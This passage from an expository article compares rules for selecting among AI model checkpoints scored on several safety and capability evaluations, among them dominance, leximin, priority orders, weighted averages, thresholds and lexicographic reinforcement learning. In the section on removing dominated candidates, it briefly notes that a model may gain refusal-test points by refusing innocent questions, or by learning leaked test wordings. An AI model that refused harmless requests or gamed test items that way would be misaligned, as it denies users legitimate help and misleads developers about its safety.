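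Their introductory example is a simplified course of radiotherapy. Two parts of a tumour each need a total dose of between 50 and 60 units, and the doctors learn the exact requirements only after the first session. Each session must deliver between 20 and 40 units to both parts, and the aim is to give as little as possible in total, because healthy tissue absorbs a share. In the worst case the total is 60. If the doctors fix both doses in advance, they need a total of 60 whatever they learn, so every first dose from 20 to 40 ties and none dominates another. If they adjust the second dose to the measurements, the first dose matters:

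| Doses the two parts need | First dose 25, second adjusted | First dose 35, second adjusted | First dose 35, second fixed at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

The second session must deliver at least 20, so a first dose of 35 brings the total to at least 55. First doses of up to 30 never force an overdose, so they are the undominated choices. Earlier methods, including the one Iancu and Trichakis used in their two-stage experiments, restricted the second decision to a linear function of the new information. Bertsimas and colleagues show that this restriction can hide dominance between first decisions. They also prove that an undominated first decision exists whenever the set of feasible first decisions is compact.

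A developer who will keep training the selected checkpoint faces a similar choice. Two checkpoints with the same current scores may respond differently to further training, and comparing those scores would not reveal the difference.

Bertsimas and colleagues measured the benefit on 250 randomly generated problems, in which a company chooses among 40 sites for its facilities before it knows the demand of 20 customers. They searched for undominated solutions with an approximate method. The search changed the choice of sites in 31% of the problems, and the median number of sites added or dropped was four. In those problems, the new choice cost a median of 0.54% less than an ordinary worst-case solution at the expected level of demand, with results ranging from 2.15% less to 1.14% more. In the demand scenario where the two solutions differed most, the median saving was 1.52%.

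The savings were larger against Iancu and Trichakis's method with a linear second-stage rule, at a median of 11.5% in the same scenario. But when the researchers kept that method's sites and re-optimised the deliveries, the median saving fell to 1.84%, so most of the 11.5% came from better deliveries rather than better sites. Breaking the tie between first decisions was worth doing in these problems, but it usually made little difference.

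### When removing a dominated candidate is a mistake

Dominance requires much weaker assumptions than the max-min rule. It compares scores only within each evaluation, so the evaluations don't need a common scale. P still dominates Q no matter which tests give half credit for failures.

Removing a dominated candidate assumes only that the developer wants a higher score on each evaluation, other things being equal. P's only advantage over Q is two points on refusals. If a few of the "harmful" requests are innocent questions that a good model should answer, P may have earned those points by being overcautious. If the requests leaked into P's training data, P may have learned to refuse those particular wordings without becoming safer. In either case, the developer would be discarding Q for no good reason, and Q might even be the better model. A developer should therefore look at the items on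 which the two candidates differ before removing one. On a 200-item refusal test, two points is a net difference of four items, which a person can read in a few minutes.

An evaluation that measures nothing of value can also prevent a justified removal. If the developer added a test of answer length and Q scored one point higher than P, P would no longer dominate Q. The suite may also lack something that matters, such as the cost of running the model, on which Q could beat P.

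Chance can also hide dominance. Suppose the table shows the true scores of P and Q, and the developer repeats all five tests with 200 new items each. To dominate Q again, P would have to match or beat it on refusals and on the four tests where their true scores are equal. If the errors are independent, this would happen less than one time in ten. If P does dominate Q, the scores still give the developer no reason to choose Q. But if neither model dominates the other, noise may be the reason, so the results don't show that each has a real strength of its own.

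The rule's main limitation is that it usually removes few candidates, and fewer as the suite grows. If ten candidates have scores that are unrelated across tests, on average about three of them are undominated with two tests and about eight with five. Real scores are often related. Dominance is common when a better-trained checkpoint improves on every test, but rarer than these figures suggest when gains in safety reduce helpfulness. P, R and S all remain because each beats each of the others on at least one test, so choosing among them means accepting a lower score on at least one test in return for a higher score on another.

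## Leximin: comparing the second-weakest score, then the third

Leximin extends the max-min comparison to choose among P, R and S. If two candidates have the same lowest score, it compares their second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest if those also tie, and so on until two scores differ.

To apply the rule, a developer sorts each candidate's scores from lowest to highest. Let σₖ(c) be the k-th lowest score of candidate c. Then c ranks above d if

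σₖ(c) > σₖ(d) at the first k where σₖ(c) ≠ σₖ(d)

| Candidate | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest | Leximin rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 60 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 80 | 1 |
| P | 60 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 90 | 2 |
| Q | 60 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 88 | 3 |
| S | 60 | 62 | 85 | 95 | 96 | 4 |
| T | 59 | 90 | 92 | 94 | 95 | 5 |

R ranks first because its second-lowest score is 75, against 70 for P and Q and 62 for S. P and Q differ only in the last column. T ranks last, although it scores at least 15 points higher than R in every column except the first.

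The leximin winner always belongs to the max-min tied set, and no other candidate dominates it. A dominating candidate would have at least one higher entry in its sorted list and no lower entries, so it would rank above the winner.

Two candidates still tie under leximin if they have the same scores in a different order. Such ties were rare in Diaz's data, but the tied candidates can differ greatly. Suppose a sixth model, U, has R's scores with two swapped, so that it scores 60 on jailbreaks and 75 on helpfulness. Leximin ranks U and R equally, even though 40% of jailbreaks succeed against U and only 25% against R.

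Leximin also depends more than the max-min rule on the tests sharing a common scale, because it compares scores at every rank. If the refusal test were harder and every candidate scored 15 points lower on it, the minimums in the example would stay the same. But R's second-lowest score would become its 65 for refusals, and P would win.

### The axioms behind leximin

Economists have shown that leximin is the only ranking rule that meets a short list of conditions. Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, gives one such derivation. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, give another and credit the argument to the economist Peter Hammond. Their theorem concerns the welfare of individuals. With evaluations in place of people, it has four conditions:

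- Independence: the ranking of two candidates depends only on their own scores.
- Strong Pareto: a candidate that dominates another ranks above it.
- Anonymity: exchanging the names of the evaluations does not change the ranking.
- Hammond equity: suppose c and d differ on only two evaluations, i and j, and sᵢ(d) < sᵢ(c) < sⱼ(c) < sⱼ(d). Then c ranks above d.

The last condition applies when both candidates score lower on i than on j. If c scores higher than d on i, and d scores higher than c on j, then c must win, no matter how small its lead on i or how large d's lead on j.

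The ranking of R above S shows how the conditions work together. They apply to every possible score vector, so the argument can use imaginary candidates X, Y and Z. Anonymity lets us sort the scores of R and S in ascending order and treat each column as one evaluation.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 60 | 62 | 85 | 95 | 96 | |
| X | 60 | 66 | 85 | 95 | 79 | 62 rises to 66, 96 falls to 79 |
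| Y | 60 | 70 | 85 | 77 | 79 | 66 rises to 70, 95 falls to 77 |
| Z | 60 | 74 | 75 | 77 | 79 | 70 rises to 74, 85 falls to 75 |
| R | 60 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 80 | the last four scores rise by 1 |

Hammond equity ranks X above S, Y above X, and Z above Y. Strong Pareto ranks R above Z, so R must rank above S. From S to Z, one score rises by 12 points and three others fall by a total of 45.

d'Aspremont and Gevers call the thinking behind the equity condition "extremist". If S's jailbreak score were 74 instead of 62, R would still win by a single point at the second rank, although S would lead by 9, 17 and 16 points at the remaining three.

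When scores describe people's welfare, there is a moral argument for leximin's strict priority for lower scores. A person who is worse off may have a stronger claim to help than someone who is better off, and nobody's claim should depend on their name. This argument doesn't apply to evaluations, so anonymity, which means ignoring which test produced a score, needs a different justification. Leximin therefore suits a suite in which the developer would be equally troubled by a given score on any test.

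A second theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers replaces Hammond equity with weaker-looking conditions. It assumes that score levels are comparable across evaluations but differences are not, and that evaluations on which all candidates score the same do not affect the ranking. Together with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, these assumptions leave only leximin and its opposite, leximax. A minimal equity condition then excludes leximax. If differences are comparable but levels are not, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity lead to ranking by the sum of the scores instead. So a developer who accepts those three conditions can choose between leximin and the sum by asking whether levels or differences are comparable across the evaluations.

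Another argument for leximin comes from problems such as sharing bandwidth in a computer network. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) explains that no user's share in a leximin allocation can grow unless a user with a smaller share loses some. This holds when allocations can vary continuously, but it can fail for a short list of checkpoints. Replacing R with P raises R's weakest score, helpfulness, from 60 to 72 and lowers only scores that were above 60. A developer who picks R therefore can't justify the choice by saying that raising any of its scores would lower a weaker one.

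### Evaluations that count the same weakness twice

Suppose the developer splits the helpfulness test into two, one about cooking and one about travel, and every candidate gets its old helpfulness score on both. R now has two scores of 60, so its second-lowest score falls from 75 to 60. P wins, and R drops to fourth place behind S.

| Evaluation divided in two | Order under leximin |
|---|---|
| None | R, P, Q, S, T |
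| Jailbreak resistance | R, S, P, Q, T |
| Helpfulness | P, Q, S, R, T |
| Refusals, honesty or coding | R, P, Q, S, T |
| All five | R, P, Q, S, T |

The candidates and their minimum scores haven't changed, so the max-min rule still permits P, Q, R and S. The two new tests don't have to give identical scores. If R scored 60 on one and 61 on the other, it would still come fourth, because S's second-lowest score is 62.

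Decision theorists have studied this problem in "games against nature", in which a person chooses a row of a table, nature determines the column, and the payoff is the number where they meet. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules for such choices axiomatically. One of his axioms is now known as column duplication. In the wording of TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), the recommended strategy should not change when we add a column that duplicates an existing one. The slides list this among the axioms that "all criteria obey", but leximin violates it. The average also violates it because it gives a duplicated test double weight: R has a higher average than P on the original five tests and a lower one after the division.

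Maskin (1979) says in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* that this axiom captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other. If a farmer has no idea whether it will rain, dividing "rain" into "rain on an even date" and "rain on an odd date" should not affect the choice of crop. Only one of the possible states will occur, and the number of ways to describe it has no bearing on its probability. Duplication does matter among people, because two people at the lowest level of welfare are worse than one.

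A suite of evaluations can resemble either case. A model that scores 60 on both honesty and jailbreaks has two weaknesses, and ranking it below a model with only one of them is reasonable. But a model that scores 60 on cooking and travel questions probably has one weakness measured by two tests. A developer who uses leximin should therefore merge tests of the same ability before comparing candidates, and should decide on the grouping before seeing the scores. Otherwise the choice between R and P may depend on how many helpfulness tests the suite happens to include.

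Leximin avoids a related fault of the max-min rule, under which one very hard test can make every candidate tie. If all five candidates scored 50 on a new test, every sorted list would start with an extra 50, and the leximin order would stay the same. Correspondingly, Maskin's derivation of leximin assumes that adding a state in which all options are equally good has no effect, while Milnor's derivation of maximin assumes that duplicating a state has no effect.

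No complete ranking can avoid both duplication effects and dominated choices. Maskin reports a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that if a rule ranks all options consistently, treats states alike, satisfies a weak form of dominance and is unaffected by duplicated states, it can depend only on the highest and lowest payoffs. Improving only a middle score therefore cannot change the ranking, which violates strong Pareto.

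One solution is to give up a complete ranking. To compare two candidates, the developer sets aside every evaluation on which the two score the same, then compares each candidate's lowest remaining score. This rule is probably equivalent to the protective criterion, which *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion* (Barberà and Jackson, 1988) characterises and compares with the better-known maximin and leximin rules. Duplicating a test doesn't change the comparison, because the developer either sets aside both copies or keeps both.

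In the example, P and Q differ only on refusals, so P wins by 90 to 88. Every other pair from the tied set differs on all five tests, and both models have a lowest score of 60, so neither wins. This leaves P, R and S, the same three that dominance left. The rule can also eliminate a model that dominance would keep. If a new model scored 60 in helpfulness, 70 on jailbreaks and 95 on everything else, R would beat it by 75 to 70 once the developer set helpfulness aside, although neither dominates the other.

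Under this rule, R ties with both P and Q even though P beats Q, so a tie no longer means that two candidates are equally good. The developer avoids the effects of duplication but often gets no decision.

### Training models to be lexicographically fair

Leximin can also be a training goal. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) apply it to models that make predictions about several demographic groups. Many definitions of fairness require equal error rates across groups, but a developer may be able to meet that requirement only by making the model worse for one group without helping any other. Minimax fairness avoids this by minimising the highest group error. With more than two groups, many models may tie on this error, and earlier work chose among them by overall accuracy. Diana and colleagues instead minimise the second-highest group error among the tied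 models, then the third-highest, and so on. They call the result a lexifair model.

Real training finds only approximate solutions, and the obvious definition of an approximate solution turns out to be unsatisfactory. Diana and colleagues show this with two models and three groups. Here are the error rates for one version of their example, including those of a mixture, which uses one of the two models at random each time:

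| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 52% | 0% | 50% |
| Half A, half B | 51% | 25% | 25% |

A is the exact lexifair solution because any use of B raises the highest error above 50%. Suppose the developer slightly misjudges the lowest achievable maximum error and puts it at 51%. The mixture then becomes eligible and wins at the next stage, since its second-highest error is 25% and A's is 50%. But the mixture's lowest error is 25%, whereas A's is zero, so a mistake of one percentage point in the first stage has caused a change of 25 points in the third.

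Diana and colleagues define an approximately lexifair model by allowing a small amount of slack at every stage. A model qualifies if there is some set of allowances, none larger than α, under which it comes close to the best available result at each stage. A and the mixture both qualify. Requiring each ranked error to be within α of the exact solution's would exclude the mixture by a wide margin, although the mixture is a reasonable result of a slightly inaccurate search. Their definition suits approximate algorithms, but a qualifying model can have ranked errors far from those of the exact solution.

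Leximin can also be hard to compute because a limit on the second-highest error isn't convex. This means that blending two acceptable models can produce an unacceptable one. For example, if one model has errors of 50% and 0% for two groups and another has 0% and 50%, each has a second-highest error of zero, but an even mixture has 25%. Standard optimisation methods may therefore fail. Diana and colleagues limit sums of errors instead. The first stage minimises the largest single group error, the second minimises the largest sum of any two group errors, and so on, with each stage keeping the limits from earlier ones. These limits are convex, and when every stage is solved exactly, they give the same solutions as the original definition. The precise relationship between the two definitions' approximate solutions is unknown.

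Each stage is a game between a "learner", which adjusts the model, and an "auditor", which sets penalties:

1. The learner proposes a model.
2. The auditor sorts the group errors and finds the limit that the model exceeds by most.
3. The auditor puts the whole penalty on the groups in that sum, or no penalty if the model meets every limit.
4. The learner changes the model to reduce the penalised errors, and the process repeats.

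The average of the learner's proposals is an approximate solution. In linear or logistic regression, the developer can average the parameters to get a single model. For classifiers, the average is a random choice among many models. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly as 1/α⁴, where α is the tolerance, so halving α requires about sixteen times as many rounds.

Diana and colleagues also prove that approximate fairness carries over from a sample to the population. Suppose that, for every model and group, the error in the sample is within β of the true error. A model that is approximately lexifair on the sample with tolerance α, for the ℓ highest errors, is then approximately lexifair in the population with tolerance

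α′ = α + 2ℓβ

This uses the convex definition, so the tolerance applies to sums of errors. With β = 2 percentage points, the extra tolerance is 4 points if the guarantee covers only the highest error and 20 points if it covers five ranks. The theorem gives an upper limit, and actual results may be much better, but the guarantee weakens as it covers more ranks.

### Leximin on normalised gains

So far, leximin has compared raw scores or error rates. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, argue that these can mislead when some groups are much harder to predict than others. They measure how much of the possible improvement over a simple baseline a model achieves for each group, and maximise the smallest of these fractions. They note that the groups can also be evaluation metrics. For the scores in the example, the formula is

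gᵢ(c) = (sᵢ(c) − bᵢ) / (mᵢ − bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the baseline's score on evaluation i and mᵢ is the best achievable score.

In one example, a model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. The possible improvement over the baseline was about ten times larger for non-white workers. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's best possible result achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline, at −74%. Maximising the smallest fraction of possible improvement achieved by either group gave both groups 57%.

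This criterion matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when there are two groups. That solution is a standard game-theory rule for dividing the gains from an agreement between two parties. With more groups, several solutions can tie, including dominated ones. Han and colleagues point to a 1983 extension that breaks such ties by leximin, which compares the second-smallest fraction next.

Suppose the baseline in the example is an older model that scored 50 on all five tests, and the best achievable score on each test is the highest in the table. The gains, as percentages of the possible improvement, are:

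| Candidate | Refusals | Jailbreaks | Honesty | Helpfulness | Coding | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 40 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 40 |
| Q | 90 | 40 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 40 |
| R | 71 | 100 | 70 | 22 | 57 | 22 |
| S | 83 | 48 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| T | 100 | 36 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 36 |

P and Q now tie for the highest minimum, and leximin selects P because P has the higher gain on refusals. R drops from first place to last because its 60 in helpfulness is far below another model's 95, whereas P's 60 on jailbreaks is closer to the best result of 75.

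Normalising the scores removes one problem with the max-min rule. If graders start giving half credit for failed helpfulness answers, the baseline, the best score and every candidate's score are rescaled together, so each candidate's share of the possible gain stays the same. But the developer still has to accept that achieving 40% of the possible gain on jailbreaks is as bad as achieving 40% in coding.

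The result also depends on how the developer sets the best achievable score. If the developer removes R from the table, the best remaining jailbreak score is S's 62. T's gain on jailbreaks then rises from 36% to 75%, and T becomes the winner. Removing the lowest-ranked candidate has changed the choice between the other two, which violates independence. Han and colleagues define the best score by what the whole class of possible models can achieve, so removing one trained model would not affect it. A developer with a handful of checkpoints would have to estimate that score or fix a target in advance.

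### Small errors in the search for a leximin solution

For a finite list of checkpoints, finding the leximin winner only requires sorting. If the options vary continuously, as they do for model parameters or the proportions in a mixture, the usual method solves a series of optimisation problems:

1. Find a solution with the highest possible lowest score.
2. Find one with the highest possible second-lowest score, without reducing the lowest score from step 1.
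3. Continue through the remaining ranks, always protecting the scores already reached.

If every step is exact, the result is a leximin solution. Abernethy and colleagues study the case where each step may fall short of the best value by up to ε. They call a set of options lexicographically stable if a small enough ε brings every ranked score as close as desired to its leximin value, or above it. They prove that every convex polytope is stable. A polytope is a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as the set of all mixtures of a finite number of models.

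The mixtures of A and B are therefore stable, though they may require a very small tolerance. If the search can exceed the lowest possible maximum error by 0.1 percentage points, the mixture it finds may use B 5% of the time. The third error is then 2.5% instead of zero, which is 25 times the tolerance. A smaller gap between A and B for group 1 would increase this multiple.

Sets with curved boundaries can be unstable. Abernethy and colleagues give an example with three scores, where x₁ lies between −1 and 0, x₂ and x₃ lie between 0 and 1, and

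x₁(x₃ − 1) ≥ x₂²

The leximin solution is (0, 0, 1), but for any tolerance ε below 1, the method can return (−ε², ε/2, 3/4). With ε = 0.01, this is (−0.0001, 0.005, 0.75). The first two scores are within 0.005 of their leximin values, but the third is 0.25 too low, and making ε smaller doesn't reduce that error. Allowing x₁ to fall slightly below zero lets x₂ rise slightly, and preserving that rise in the last step prevents x₃ from exceeding 0.75.

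A finite list of candidates is always stable if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between scores at the same rank. For the five candidates with whole-number scores, any tolerance below one point gives R. With a tolerance of exactly one point, the method could choose T in the first step and keep it to the end. However, exact sorting does not account for measurement error. Leximin compares the second-lowest scores only if the lowest scores are exactly equal, so a half-point change in R's helpfulness score could decide the choice before R's 75 counted.

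Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, suggest that an approximate version of leximin may sometimes be better than the exact rule. (They call leximin "leximax.") Under the exact rule, a solution that gives every group a utility of 0.01 beats one that gives a single group 0 and all the others 1. They propose a version that ignores insignificant differences. One of their definitions keeps its guarantee when the utilities contain noise, but some problems have no solution that satisfies it.

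### Replacing the series of steps with one formula

Instead of solving one problem for each rank, an optimiser can minimise the exponential loss,

L(x) = exp(−c·x₁) + exp(−c·x₂) + … + exp(−c·xₙ)

The constant c controls how strongly low scores affect the total. When c is large, the lowest score accounts for almost all of the loss. If two candidates have the same lowest score, those terms cancel and the second-lowest score matters most. When c is close to zero, the formula ranks candidates by their average. The five candidates show the change from one to the other:

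| c (per point) | Order from lowest loss to highest |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | T, S, R, P, Q |
| 0.1 | T, R, S, P, Q |
| 0.2 | R, T, P, Q, S |
| 0.5 | R, P, Q, S, T |

The first row lists the candidates in order of their averages, and the last lists them in leximin order. R overtakes T somewhere between c = 0.17 and c = 0.18. A developer who uses this formula with a moderate c is therefore not applying leximin exactly and may select a candidate outside the max-min tied set.

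Abernethy and colleagues prove that, for a stable set, the solution with the smallest loss approaches the leximin solution as c grows. The condition that makes the step-by-step method tolerate small errors is therefore also enough to make the formula work. For unstable sets, the formula can fail. They construct a set of vectors with eight or more scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, in which the highest score of the solution with the smallest loss stays at least 0.5 below its leximin value for every c from 2 upwards.

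How quickly a score approaches its leximin value as c grows depends on its rank. The two lowest scores are always close to their leximin values when c is large, whether or not the set is stable. With n scores and exact minimisation, the lowest falls short of its leximin value by at most ln(n)/c and the second-lowest by at most ln(n − 1)/c. For five evaluations and c = 0.5, these limits are 3.2 and 2.8 points.

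There is no such general limit from the third rank upwards. For example, the options might be two solutions with scores of (0.1, 0.1, 100) and (0, 66.7, 66.7), plus their mixtures. The first is the leximin solution because its lowest score is 0.1 points higher. But its loss exceeds the second's until c reaches about 7, whereas 0.5 was enough to put all five candidates in leximin order. The required c grows without limit as the 0.1-point advantage shrinks towards zero. At moderate values of c, the formula selects a solution close to (0, 66.7, 66.7), where the highest score is about 33 points below its leximin value and the second-lowest is more than 60 points above its own. That is a large error if the goal is leximin, though many developers would probably prefer the result.

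## Fixed priority orders, averages and tolerance bands

Leximin treats every evaluation alike. A developer who considers some evaluations more important can put the evaluations in a fixed priority order and break ties in that order. If refusals come first, the developer picks the tied candidate with the highest refusal score and looks at the next evaluation only if several candidates share that score. In the example, this selects P, which scores 90 on refusals.

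If evaluation 1 is the most important, evaluation 2 the next, and so on, then c ranks above d if

sₖ(c) > sₖ(d) at the first k where sₖ(c) ≠ sₖ(d)

The formula for leximin looks the same but uses the sorted scores σₖ, so it can start with a different test for each candidate, whereas a priority order starts with the same named test for every candidate, whether the scores on it are low or high.

### What a ranking of importance assumes

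An order that puts jailbreaks or honesty first selects R from the tied set, and one that puts helpfulness or coding first selects S. In each case a single candidate has the highest score on the first evaluation, so the other four evaluations don't affect the result. Of the 120 possible orders, 24 select P, 48 select R and 48 select S. None selects Q, because a dominated candidate can't win under an order that includes all the evaluations.

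Like dominance, a priority order needs no common scale. Adding a second copy of a test after the original doesn't change how it ranks the models. It is the kind of rule that Arrow's theorem still allows when scores on different evaluations can't be compared at all.

In exchange, the developer has to accept that the smallest lead on a more important test outweighs any loss on less important ones. P beats S by five points on refusals, while S leads by 23 points in helpfulness and 22 in coding. P would still win if its lead on refusals were a tenth of a point. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) makes the same objection, pointing out that even among house buyers who care most about price, hardly any would turn down a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

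Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, excludes such preferences by an axiom called continuity. Under this axiom, if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r must be exactly as good as q. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from Hausner's 1954 theorem that anyone who drops continuity but keeps the other axioms ranks options by a list of utilities in priority order. It then describes a case where dropping continuity might be reasonable. If one outcome is so unsafe that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe option, no gamble can satisfy the axiom. Every real model has some chance of a serious failure, so a developer with these preferences would always choose the model with the smallest chance, however useless it was. That may be right when the failure is a catastrophe,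 but a two-point gap on a refusal test is weak evidence of which model is more likely to cause one.

The order itself may also be hard to justify. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a search with four objectives. Two of them had no natural order, so the researchers planned experiments with two different orders. A developer can easily do the same with a list of candidates. If refusals and jailbreaks are equally important, putting each first in turn shows that the choice between P and R depends on a ranking the developer can't defend.

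Software that builds machine-learning models automatically uses priority orders to pick a final model. *Lexidate* (Hernandez, Saini and Moore, 2024) describes a tool that keeps the most accurate models, then the simplest of those, and picks one at random if several remain. During the search, the tool uses lexicase selection, which shuffles the test cases into a new order each time it chooses a model to modify further. A random order of whole evaluations, applied to the tied set, would select P with probability 1/5 and R and S with probability 2/5 each. This avoids ranking the evaluations and suits a search that needs many different models, but a developer who wants to release one model would be choosing it partly at random.

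### Averages and exchange rates

Choosing the model with the highest average from the tied set gives S, with 79.6 against 73.8 for R, 73.2 for P and 72.8 for Q. Using an average means accepting exchange rates between scores. With equal weights, one point on any test offsets one point on any other, so S's 60-point total lead over R on refusals, helpfulness and coding outweighs its 31-point total deficit on jailbreaks and honesty.

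A developer who adopted the max-min rule because strength in one area doesn't make up for failure in another may find it inconsistent to break ties by average. It is consistent if the developer thinks that scores can offset each other once they all reach a certain level. All four tied candidates score at least 60 everywhere, and the developer then uses the average to choose among them.

R wins instead of S if each of the three safety tests (refusals, jailbreaks and honesty) is weighted more than about 2.1 times as heavily as helpfulness or coding. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, consider a weighted sum a good choice when the objectives have a common unit such as money. In most other cases, they argue, setting the weights takes considerable expertise and preliminary work. A developer who can't name exact weights may still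 be confident of a range, such as jailbreaks counting at least three times as much as coding, and that is sometimes enough to settle the choice.

Very unequal weights can give the same ranking as a priority order if the scores are whole numbers. For two tests scored from 0 to 100, ranking models by 101 × refusals + coding always puts refusals first, because a one-point lead in refusals adds 101 and coding scores can differ by at most 100. If scores can take any value in a range, no formula can map every pair of scores to a single number and preserve their priority order, as Shakerinava and colleagues note.

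The weights are also easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and grades each idea on nine yes-or-no items, five of them primary. The reward is the number of primary items met if that number is at least four, and otherwise the number of all items met. Under the published formula, an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7, while one that meets all nine earns 5, so the reward isn't lexicographic, although the paper calls it that. Giving each primary item a weight of 5 and each secondary item a weight of 1 would give primary items strict priority, because four secondary items could never outweigh one primary item.

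### Thresholds followed by a second criterion

A developer can also require a minimum score on the important evaluations, then use another criterion to choose among the candidates that meet it. For example, Microsoft's *Tune User Defined Function*, a guide to the model-tuning library FLAML, explains how to require a precision of at least 0.9 while optimising a different metric.

Suppose the developer requires a score of at least 85 on refusals and then picks the tied model with the highest coding score. P, Q and S pass, and S wins with 96. If the developer requires 86 instead, S fails, and P and Q tie at 74 on coding. Differences in refusal scores above the threshold no longer matter, so a tiny lead there can't decide the choice, but a one-point change in the threshold can still change the winner.

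With several thresholds, it may be impossible to meet all of them. Thresholded lexicographic ordering handles this by ranking them too. It replaces each score by the threshold if the score is higher,

min(sₖ(c), τₖ)

and then compares the results in priority order. (The last evaluation has no threshold.) Two candidates that both pass the first threshold therefore tie there, and the second evaluation decides. If both fail the first threshold, the one that comes closer to it wins, even if the difference is minute.

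*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes a threshold stricter to allow for measurement error. Its method first trains a language model to be as helpful as possible under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then tests whether the trained model stays within the real limit with high confidence. The experiments covered three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On a 200-item jailbreak test, a one-sided 95% test of this kind would let P's score of 60 pass a threshold of 54 but not 55.

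### Priority orders in reinforcement learning

A threshold requires the developer to know what level of safety is achievable. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present algorithms for cases where the developer wants a policy that is as safe as possible and, subject to that, as good as possible at its task. The agent receives a separate reward signal for each objective. For each reward, a function Qᵢ(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The agent then chooses an action as follows:

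1. Start with all available actions.
2. Find the highest value of Q₁ among them, and discard every action that falls short of it by more than a slack τ.
3. Do the same with Q₂ for the remaining actions, then with Q₃, and so on.
4. Pick at random from the actions that are left.

At first the agent also takes a random action fairly often, so that it explores, and it does this less and less as training continues. After each action it updates its estimates:

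Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α ( Rᵢ + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) )

Here α is the learning rate, Rᵢ is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γᵢ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The update is ordinary Q-learning except that the maximum covers only the actions in s′ that remain after the comparisons on more important rewards. If it covered every action, the value estimates would include task rewards from actions that the agent will reject as unsafe.

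For example, a driving agent might estimate safety at 10 for braking, 9.95 for slowing down and 8 for maintaining speed, with speed rewards of 2, 7 and 9 respectively. With no slack, it brakes. With a slack of 0.1, braking and slowing down both pass the safety comparison, and the agent slows down, which has the higher speed reward. With a slack of 3, all three actions pass the safety comparison. Slowing down and maintaining speed also pass the speed comparison, since 7 is within 3 of 9, so the agent picks one of them at random.

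The slack has to be positive because the estimates contain errors while the agent is learning. Two equally safe actions would almost never have exactly equal estimates, so without slack the speed reward would have no influence. To guarantee an optimal policy, τ must also be smaller than the gap between the true values of any two actions that differ. Skalse and colleagues admit that a developer generally can't know this limit in advance. For any other τ, they prove a weaker guarantee, under which the policy's eventual loss on the most important reward is at most

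τ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 100 times the slack, because the agent can give up a little safety at every step. The paper also presents a second family of algorithms, which adjust the policy's parameters directly. These improve each reward in turn while keeping the more important rewards within τ of the level already reached, and τ shrinks during training.

Skalse and colleagues compared several lexicographic algorithms with three methods that use fixed limits on safety or reward, running each algorithm ten times in three simulated environments. In a grid with dangerous squares, one lexicographic algorithm was the safest but earned no reward, while two others were as safe as most of the competing methods and earned more reward than any of them. At a busy road junction, no algorithm learned to avoid collisions better than an agent acting at random, though they learned to reach the destination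 more often. Skalse and colleagues regard this as failing gracefully. For a safety objective it could be dangerous, because the priority order returns its best policy even if that policy isn't safe, whereas a fixed threshold would have shown that no policy passed.

Tercan and Prabhu later criticised the small slack because it amounts to a strict priority order, so users can't say they would give up a meaningful amount of safety for speed. They prefer thresholds, but found that earlier threshold algorithms based on Q-learning also perform badly, for example when the main objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route. Their alternative adjusts the policy in the direction that most improves the first unmet objective without making more important ones worse.

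### Why the second evaluation rarely counts

Evaluation scores have the same problem that makes slack necessary in reinforcement learning. Two candidates of equal ability tie about 4% of the time on a 200-item test. If results on different tests are independent, a priority order would reach its second evaluation in about one comparison in 25 and its third in about one in 600. With 20,000 items per test, it would reach the second in about one in 250. Longer tests therefore make the later evaluations matter less, and a developer who ranks five evaluations will usually choose by the first alone.

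Ties are more common when the first criterion is a worst case. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) plans routes with the first priority of keeping the largest single cost low. Once a route has incurred a large cost, all continuations with smaller costs tie, and the later objectives can determine the choice. The algorithm still includes a slack to allow for actions whose values are very close to the best but not equal to it.

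For a list of candidates, the equivalent of slack is a tolerance band, a margin within which two scores count as equal. In the example, a one-point band on the worst-case score adds T to the tied set, since 59 is within one point of 60. Leximin then ignores the difference between the lowest scores and compares the second-lowest, where T has 90 and R has 75.

| Tie-breaking rule | Selected with exact ties | Selected with a one-point band |
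|---|---|---|
| Leximin | R | T |
| Average | S | T |
| Refusals first | P | T |
| Jailbreaks first | R | R |

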